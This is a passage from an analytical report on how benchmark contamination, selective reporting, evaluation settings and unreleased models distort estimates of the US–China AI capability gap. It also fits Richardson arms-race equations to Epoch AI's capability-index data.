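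By November, models were familiar with DeepSWE itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested them on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both models lost similar amounts, so the gap between them shrank only from 8.0 points to 5.5. The experiment included no American models, so it can't show how much the gap between American and Chinese models would change.

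### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead by choosing which scores to publish, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose an AI model's results on many tests are normally distributed around its true level, with a standard deviation of 3 index points. If the developer publishes only the better half, the average will be 2.4 points too high, or about two months of progress at the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year. The measured gap between two rivals would still be accurate if both were equally selective.

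The newest data are the most exposed to this problem. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for leading AI models come from their developers and that independent checks arrive weeks to months later. A graph of capability over time could therefore be most inflated in its last few points, where an analyst would look for acceleration.

Outsiders can detect selective reporting by running the tests a developer left out. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private PortBench test it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai published no results for hacking ability. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which tests it, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. The remedy is for testers to commit to a list of tests in advance and publish every result.

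### Prompts, tools and budgets

An AI model's score also depends on how the tester runs the model. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai to ask AI models for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt.

Tools and budgets matter more on long tasks. DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Model Drop*, while CAISI measured 73.6%. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets (limits on how much text the AI model can process). CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 81.0%, so the American lead is 7.4 points on CAISI's figures. The lead would be only 0.4 points if CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 were compared with DeepSeek's figure for V4 Pro.

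Such mixtures are common. Ho and colleagues warn that the outside scores in their index generally come from running different AI models with different agent software. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 appeared to be better at agentic coding than GPT-6, based on published scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objected that developers had disclosed too little about their prompts, tools and methods for such comparisons to mean much.

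The usual correction is to run every AI model in the same way. But equal conditions can still favor one AI model, because the same agent software may suit it better than another. An equal token budget also doesn't account for prices, since a cheaper AI model could do more work for the same money.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' capabilities. That makes sense for comparing what two countries have built, but the results overstate what an ordinary customer can use.

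### AI models kept inside the company

Public scores can also be too low, because a company may not have released its best AI model yet. The delay before release is the deployment lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

If A keeps its AI models private for a time L_A and B for L_B, then

true lag = public lag + L_A − L_B

If B publicly trails A by eight months and their delays are equal, B's true lag is also eight months. If A waits six months and B two, the same public lag means a true lag of twelve months. If A's delay is getting longer, A's public progress will understate its real progress.

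Including one more AI model can change the measured gap between American and Chinese AI. CAISI's May 2026 timeline covered publicly released models, and its July assessment added Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The best American score is therefore 19 points above GLM-5.2's without Mythos Preview and 36 points above it with Mythos Preview.

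To correct for hidden AI models, evaluators need access to them before release, as METR had at Anthropic. But access to one side's AI models gives only L_A, and the formula requires the difference between the two sides' values.

### Two months behind, or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

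The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the AI model trails the frontier by roughly three to six months in reasoning and is slightly worse than leading closed AI models on agent tasks. The disagreement with DeepSeek's own estimate is therefore two to five months, not six.

To make the comparison fair, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the same agent software and token budgets throughout, and ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it hadn't accidentally impaired the model's performance. That check is less informative about long tasks such as those in SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's and DeepSeek's scores differ by 7 points.

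Two of the nine tests were held out, meaning that the questions weren't public. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's results suggest it should match:

| Test | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held out | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench | Held out | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 74% | 79% | −5 |
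| GPQA Diamond | Public | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Public | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Public | 97% | 92% | +5 |

V4 Pro does worst on the held-out tests, as we would expect if its public scores were inflated. But it does almost as badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The model may instead be weaker at hacking, abstract puzzles and long programming tasks than at mathematics and science questions. In that case DeepSeek's results and CAISI's could both be accurate, and the disagreement would be about which skills to count.

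CAISI weights its five domains equally, but hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each, so the three tests on which V4 Pro does worst make up half the total. With those weights, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 7.7 points. With equal weight for every test, it trails by 4.8. Choosing the tests in advance prevents CAISI from picking them to suit the result, but it doesn't make either set of weights correct.

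CAISI also has a conflict of interest, since it is part of the US government and is grading a Chinese rival. It built PortBench itself and keeps the tasks secret, which protects against contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults or for features that favour American AI models.

Rival developers may also have unequal access to the private questions. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI accessed the American models through cloud services but ran the Chinese ones on its own servers. The private tasks could therefore, in principle, have passed through American companies' systems, though there is no evidence that anyone trained on them.

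These objections don't show that the eight-month estimate is wrong, and CAISI disclosed much more about its methods than developers usually do. An evaluator from a neutral country could settle some of the doubts by running the private tests on both sides' models. A UK–US study in July, reported by Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, involved a second government, but Britain is an American ally. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in that study, and top American models, which the study did not name, averaged 76.2%.

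### Reacting to the published score

In an arms race, each side responds to what it believes about the other. If A overestimates B's capability by v, A's true capability follows

dx/dt = k(y + v) − ax + g

If A permanently overestimates B's capability by 5 units in the mild race, while B sees A's correctly, A settles at 13.3 and B at 11.7, instead of 10 each. A builds more in response to capability B doesn't have, and B then responds to A's real increase.

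DeepSeek's releases show how much perceptions can matter. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's R1 model raised fears in January 2025 that China was catching up and briefly lowered American share prices. The reaction to V4 was more muted.

Publishing a score can therefore be strategic, because a high score attracts customers and investors but may also alarm a rival government. In July 2026, China Daily's *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) appeared four days before Shen reported the UK–US results. Both accounts could be accurate, since they covered different tests, but they would give readers very different ideas of the gap.

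It isn't clear which way a published gap pushes policy. The alarm over R1 fits Richardson's reaction term. But McGuire treats the American lead of about seven months as evidence that export controls work, and argues for tightening them to stretch the lead to years. These controls act on China's progress instead of America's, so a modeller would have to put the response in the equation for China (B), as a brake that America (A) applies whether China looks weak or strong.

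## Measuring a US–China gap and fitting a race equation to it

Three estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI were circulating in spring 2026. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead at 2.7%, Epoch AI put it at seven months on average since 2023, and CAISI put it at eight months. These figures can't be averaged or ranked, because each measures something different.

### What the three estimates measure

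Stanford's percentage compares user-preference ratings for the best AI model from each country. These are Elo ratings, so only the difference between them is meaningful. If the Chinese model's rating was about 1,450, a 2.7% lead is 39 points. Under the Elo formula, users would then prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The seven-month gap that Epoch AI published in January is a time lag. For each day, Epoch AI took the ECI of the best Chinese model so far and found the last day on which the best American model was no better, counting models within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

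CAISI's eight months is also a lag, between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5. But CAISI also published scores, which put GPT-5.5 (1,260) 460 points ahead of V4 Pro (800). The odds of solving a task triple with every 200 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times V4 Pro's. It should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple could plausibly be between 10 and 16.

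CAISI and Epoch AI agree about V4 Pro itself. In Epoch AI's September data it has an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out. But Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot had released four days earlier, scored higher, at 151.0. That beat GPT-5 Pro, which held the American record until 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. Choosing between these two Chinese models, which are 1.8 points apart, changes the measured lag by more than three months.

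### Estimates since July

In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Yet the Chinese models' scores were furthest behind in hacking, because American models had improved so quickly at it that four months made a large difference.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) estimated that the model was at least four months behind and probably six. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". American progress on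 the ECI was half a point a month with the non-reasoning models and has been 1.2 points a month since.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government study, covered only hacking, so it didn't settle the size of the overall US–China gap. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its overall hacking score had an unusually wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

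In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%, which it called the lowest on record. A month later, the ECI suggested the opposite. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168. If Kimi K3 were still the best Chinese model, the gap would be almost 17 points. The true gap is probably smaller, since Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

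Artificial Analysis' index has more recent scores for both countries. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the Chinese model 55 points on version 4.3.2. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. The article also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had taken 93 days to reach the level of an American model on another index.

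Four days later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) gave the gap on Artificial Analysis' index as 18 points, up from 4 in January. By then the index had reached version 5, which gives private questions 60% of the weight and complex agent tasks 55%. The best Chinese score was 47, for MiniMax-M4, which implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost at least 8 points even though the model hadn't changed. Not all of the widening comes from the new weighting. Huxiu attributes the latest increase, from 12 points to 18, to new releases, which raised the best American score by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month.

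| Published in 2026 | Source | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Epoch AI | 7 months (average since 2023) | Lag on the ECI |
| Spring | Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% | User-preference ratings |
| May | CAISI | 8 months, 460 points | Lag, and odds of solving a task |
| July | CAISI | 6 months | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
| October | China Daily | About 3% | Performance |
| 4 December | EconoTimes | 93 days, 11–12 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro on two different indices |
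| 8 December | Huxiu | 18 points | Artificial Analysis' index, version 5 |

### The same gap in points and in hours

Even with one index, one edition and one pair of countries, the gap can narrow on one scale and widen on another. Epoch AI's September data include both countries' models up to August 2026. On 18 November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro set an American record of 153.1. The best Chinese model was Kimi K2 Thinking, at 146.1, which CAISI also considered China's most capable model when it came out. On 16 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the American record at 162.5, and Kimi K3 set a Chinese record of 157.3. The gap had narrowed from 7.0 points to 5.2.

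Ho and colleagues' 2025 formula converts the scores to time horizons, with each ECI point lengthening the horizon by about 17%. The results are only illustrative because METR's own measurements are unreliable at this level.

| | 18 November 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model | 153.1 points, 4.8 hours | 162.5 points, 20.9 hours |
| Best Chinese model | 146.1 points, 1.7 hours | 157.3 points, 9.4 hours |
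| Gap in points | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Gap in hours | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| Ratio of horizons | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The gap shrank by a quarter when measured in points but grew 3.6-fold when measured in hours. In a race equation where each side responds to the difference between them, the pressure on China to catch up would have eased if the gap were measured in points and more than tripled if it were measured in hours.

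This reversal doesn't depend much on the exact conversion rate. At half the rate, the gap in hours would still have grown by 64%. It would have shrunk only if each point lengthened the horizon by less than about 3%.

The scores are a bigger source of doubt. Their 90% intervals are 151.3 to 155.1 for Gemini 3 Pro, 143.6 to 147.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking, 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the change in the gap would be −1.8 points, with a 90% interval from −6.7 to +3.1 and about a 73% chance that the gap narrowed. The widening in hours is more certain. With the November values held fixed, it would disappear only if the true gap in July was below about one point, which has roughly a 5% chance.

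The errors aren't independent, because the AI models took many of the same tests. Epoch AI's new Bayesian method can account for this. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The same calculation could give the probability that a gap has narrowed.

Refitting the index also changes the measured gap. Epoch AI's December 2025 edition put Gemini 3 Pro 8.9 points ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. The lead was 7.9 points in the mid-2026 edition used for Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, and 7.0 by September. Refits therefore reduced the gap between two finished models by about two points, slightly more than the narrowing from November to July.

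### How the choice of dates changes the result

November and July are not neutral choices, because a new release can change the gap overnight:

| Date | Event | Gap in points | Gap in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Day before Gemini 3 Pro | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| 15 July 2026 | Day before Kimi K3 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
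| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 11.5 |

The gap widened on both scales from 18 November to 23 April, then narrowed on both by 16 July. If the comparison starts one day earlier, on 17 November, the gap widens by July even in points, from 4.2 to 5.2. The reversal therefore holds for the dates in the worked example, but many other pairs of dates don't show it.

Averaging over a period avoids this sensitivity to single releases. From January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is close to a US–China comparison, though some of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models are closed. But a five-month average can't show whether the gap widened or narrowed during that time.

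### The lag equation

A lag escapes the problem of scale, as the earlier rescaling rules imply. It also has its own equation of motion. Let x_L(t) be the leader's capability and x_F(t) the follower's. The lag τ is the time since the leader was where the follower is now:

x_F(t) = x_L(t − τ)

Differentiating both sides with respect to t, and remembering that τ itself changes, gives

x_F′(t) = x_L′(t − τ) × (1 − τ′)

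and therefore

τ′ = 1 − x_F′(t)/x_L′(t − τ)

The lag shrinks when the follower is improving faster than the leader did at the same level. The leader's current rate of improvement isn't in the formula, so the lag can shrink while the gap in points grows.

Suppose we rescale both sides' capability with any smooth increasing function f. The follower's speed becomes f′(x_F(t)) × x_F′(t), and the leader's past speed becomes f′(x_L(t − τ)) × x_L′(t − τ). Because τ is defined so that x_F(t) = x_L(t − τ), the two f′ factors are equal and cancel. The equation therefore gives the same τ′ in ECI points, in hours or on any other shared scale that keeps the order.

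Epoch AI's American trend line rises by 14.2 points a year. It passed Kimi K2 Thinking's level around 27 April 2025 and Kimi K3's around 10 February 2026, so the lag was 6.7 months on 18 November 2025 and 5.1 months on 16 July 2026. Between those two dates the Chinese record rose at 17.1 points a year, which gives τ′ = 1 − 17.1/14.2 ≈ −0.2, meaning the lag shrank by about a fifth of a month per month. The same rate can be calculated from the dates alone. The American trend took 289 days to cover a range that China covered in 240, so the lag shrank by 49 days in 240.

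### Steps, trend lines and overtaking

Real capability records rise in steps. Between Chinese releases x_F′ is zero, so τ′ is 1 and the lag grows by a day every day until a release cuts it at once. The lag, counted from the day the American record first passed the Chinese level, was 216 days on both 18 November 2025 and 15 July 2026. It fell to 133 days the next day, when Kimi K3 came out.

The American record has steps too, so there may never have been an American record-holder at the follower's exact level. On the day before o3 came out, the record was 144.6, and on the day itself it was 147.1. Kimi K2 Thinking's 146.1 falls in between. Analysts have to choose a rule for such cases, and the rules disagree:

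| Lag in months | 18 Nov 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | 15 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since the American record passed the Chinese level | 7.1 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| The same, counting models within one point as equal | 5.3 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Best Chinese model against the American trend line | 6.7 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| Chinese trend line against the American trend line | 5.8 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

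The bottom row reverses the conclusion. A straight line through the Chinese records from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3 rises by 10.7 points a year, more slowly than the American line, so the lag grows by two months between November and July. Kimi K3 is about three points above the Chinese line, a difference this fit treats as chance. If Kimi K3 instead marks the start of faster Chinese progress, a straight line through 18 months of data will miss the change. CAISI also fits straight lines to each country's record-setting models, starting with OpenAI's o1, but it publishes a 95% confidence band around them, which shows how uncertain the fit is.

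Statistical tolerance has a similar effect. In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The average lag under this rule was four months, but it would have been six if the open model's best estimate had to be higher.

Uncertainty in the scores makes the lag uncertain too. Even if the American trend line is exactly right, Kimi K3's 90% interval corresponds to a lag of 3.1 to 7.3 months. For Kimi K2 Thinking in November, the range was 5.6 to 8.8 months.

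A more basic limit is that the leader has no lag, because nobody reached its level earlier. If Kimi K3 had scored 165, above every earlier American score, the equation would have had no solution until the two countries swapped roles. A race model therefore can't replace both countries' capabilities with a lag. It could make the leader speed up as the lag shrinks, but it would still need a unit to measure that speedup.

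### What parallel trends can identify

To fit Richardson's equations, let x be American capability and y Chinese capability, both in ECI points. Suppose for the moment that China follows a constant distance d behind, so that y = x − d. Substituting this into the American equation gives

dx/dt = k(x − d) − ax + g = (k − a)x + (g − kd)

The data then determine only two numbers for the United States, the slope k − a and the constant g − kd. Even precise estimates of these two numbers don't determine k, a or g separately. Richardson's spending figures from before 1914 also gave only k − a.

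If both records also rise in straight lines, the slope is zero and k equals a. For example, suppose both countries gain 14 points a year and China is 7 points behind. Then l equals b for China, and h must be 14 − 7l. Each row below reproduces that history exactly. The last two columns show what would happen if American progress suddenly stopped.

| Reaction and fatigue (l = b, per year) | Grievance (h, points per year) | American lead after six months | After a year |
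|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0 | −7.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

In the top row, China's progress doesn't depend on the United States, and China is 7 points ahead within a year. In the bottom row, all of China's progress is a response to being behind, so it slows down as it catches up and never overtakes. A government considering a unilateral pause would want to know which is right, but it can't find out from past scores, however precise they are.

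There are good reasons to expect parallel growth even without rivalry. Developers everywhere have been buying more hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although 72% of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China. New methods also spread. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and both countries' records jumped. These jumps look like a reaction, but they could equally have come from two groups of engineers adopting the same idea.

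### A fit to the ECI data

The real records aren't perfectly parallel, so a least-squares fit can estimate each coefficient separately. Each column in the table below comes from a fit to six quarters of September ECI data, which relates a country's gain over a quarter to both countries' records at the start of that quarter. The coefficients are per year, and the ± figures are standard errors.

| Coefficient | Quarters starting 1 January 2025 | Quarters starting 1 February 2025 |
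|---|---|---|
| k (American reaction) | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 3.6 ± 2.8 |
| a (American fatigue) | 0.5 ± 0.7 | 2.4 ± 1.8 |
| k − a | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 1.2 ± 1.2 |
| l (Chinese reaction) | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |
| b (Chinese fatigue) | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 0.9 |
| l − b | −0.7 ± 0.2 | −0.5 ± 0.4 |

Moving the start of each quarter by one month more than triples k and increases a almost fivefold. As expected from the algebra, k − a is less uncertain than k or a alone. In both columns kl exceeds ab, which would make the race unstable, but the errors in k and a are so large that this is very weak evidence of instability.

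The Chinese coefficients look much better, but the shape of the data would produce nearly the same result if China didn't react to American progress at all. The estimate is five or six times its standard error, which might lead an analyst to conclude that China reacts strongly.

The series records the best release so far, so it stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps. Suppose China's underlying capability rises in a straight line, and the published record trails the line by an amount that depends on when the last release happened. If the record is unusually far below the line at the start of a quarter, it will usually gain a lot by the end, because a release is due. In the fitted equation, low scores followed by large gains show up as strong fatigue. The equation must also include something that represents the rising line, and the American record does that well because it rises over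 the same period, so the fit shows a reaction to the United States.

If the shortfall at the start of one quarter doesn't predict the shortfall at the start of the next, each shortfall disappears within a quarter on average. This false effect should then produce a fatigue coefficient of 1 per quarter, or 4 per year, and a similar reaction coefficient if the American record follows its own line closely. The fitted values for China are 3.3 and 4.2 for fatigue, and 2.6 and 3.7 for reaction.

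One check is to replace the American record with the calendar date, which can't make Chinese developers compete harder. The date accounts for nearly as much of the variation in Chinese gains as the American record does in the January series (88% compared with 92%), but clearly less in the February series (70% compared with 94%). The February difference might reflect a real link between the countries. But each fit has three coefficients and only six data points, and a link could also mean that Chinese developers learn from American models rather than compete harder because of them.

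Records also never fall, so a country whose capability declined because it lost its best researchers or much of its hardware would appear unchanged. And the highest score is likely to be too high by chance, especially when a country has several models near the top. On 16 July 2026, three American models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, were within 1.5 points of each other. If they were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate their capability by about 1.5 points on average. China's best model, Kimi K3, was almost four points ahead of its next best, so some of the 5.2-point gap may come from this effect. The biases discussed earlier would add to the problem.

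### What would reveal a reaction

Separating k from a requires an event that changes one country's capability without directly affecting the other's. The closest events in the existing data are unexpectedly strong releases. DeepSeek-R1 raised the Chinese record by 6.6 points in January 2025, and Kimi K3 raised it by 3.8 points in July 2026. If the United States reacts to such releases, its progress should speed up afterwards.

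The American record rose by about 11.5 points in the 116 days between the releases of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2, compared with the 4.5 points predicted by the trend line. It rose by 4.4 points in the 116 days after DeepSeek-R1, almost exactly the trend, even though DeepSeek-R1 was the larger surprise.

Neither case is strong evidence. Developers plan and train large models over many months, so most of what they released within four months was probably already under way. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026, which could explain the surge without Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from a later edition of the ECI than the other scores, though the change of method moved scores by only about a point on average.

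A long-lasting shock would give the other side time to respond. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes two pressures on Chinese developers, export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one). These could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If American progress then slowed, that would suggest Chinese competition had been driving some of that progress.

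This would take time to detect. Suppose the measures halve Chinese progress to 7 points a year, and that k and a are both 0.5 for the United States, as k was in the sharp race. Starting from a 7-point lead, the United States would gain 12.5 points in the first year instead of 14. That 1.5-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on a single leading model's score. After two years the difference would be about 5 points, which an analyst might detect if nothing else had changed.

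The two measures could also test different coefficients. Chip controls reduce China's ability to build, which lowers y, so they could reveal k. But they may also leave more chips for American developers and speed up American progress, which would hide any American slowdown. Governments may also tighten the controls because Chinese AI is improving, in which case the controls are part of the race rather than an outside shock to it. Stopping distillation cuts a channel through which American progress raises Chinese capability, which in the equations mainly lowers l. A Chinese slowdown afterwards would show how much China had been learning from American models, but not whether either country speeds up because it fears the other.
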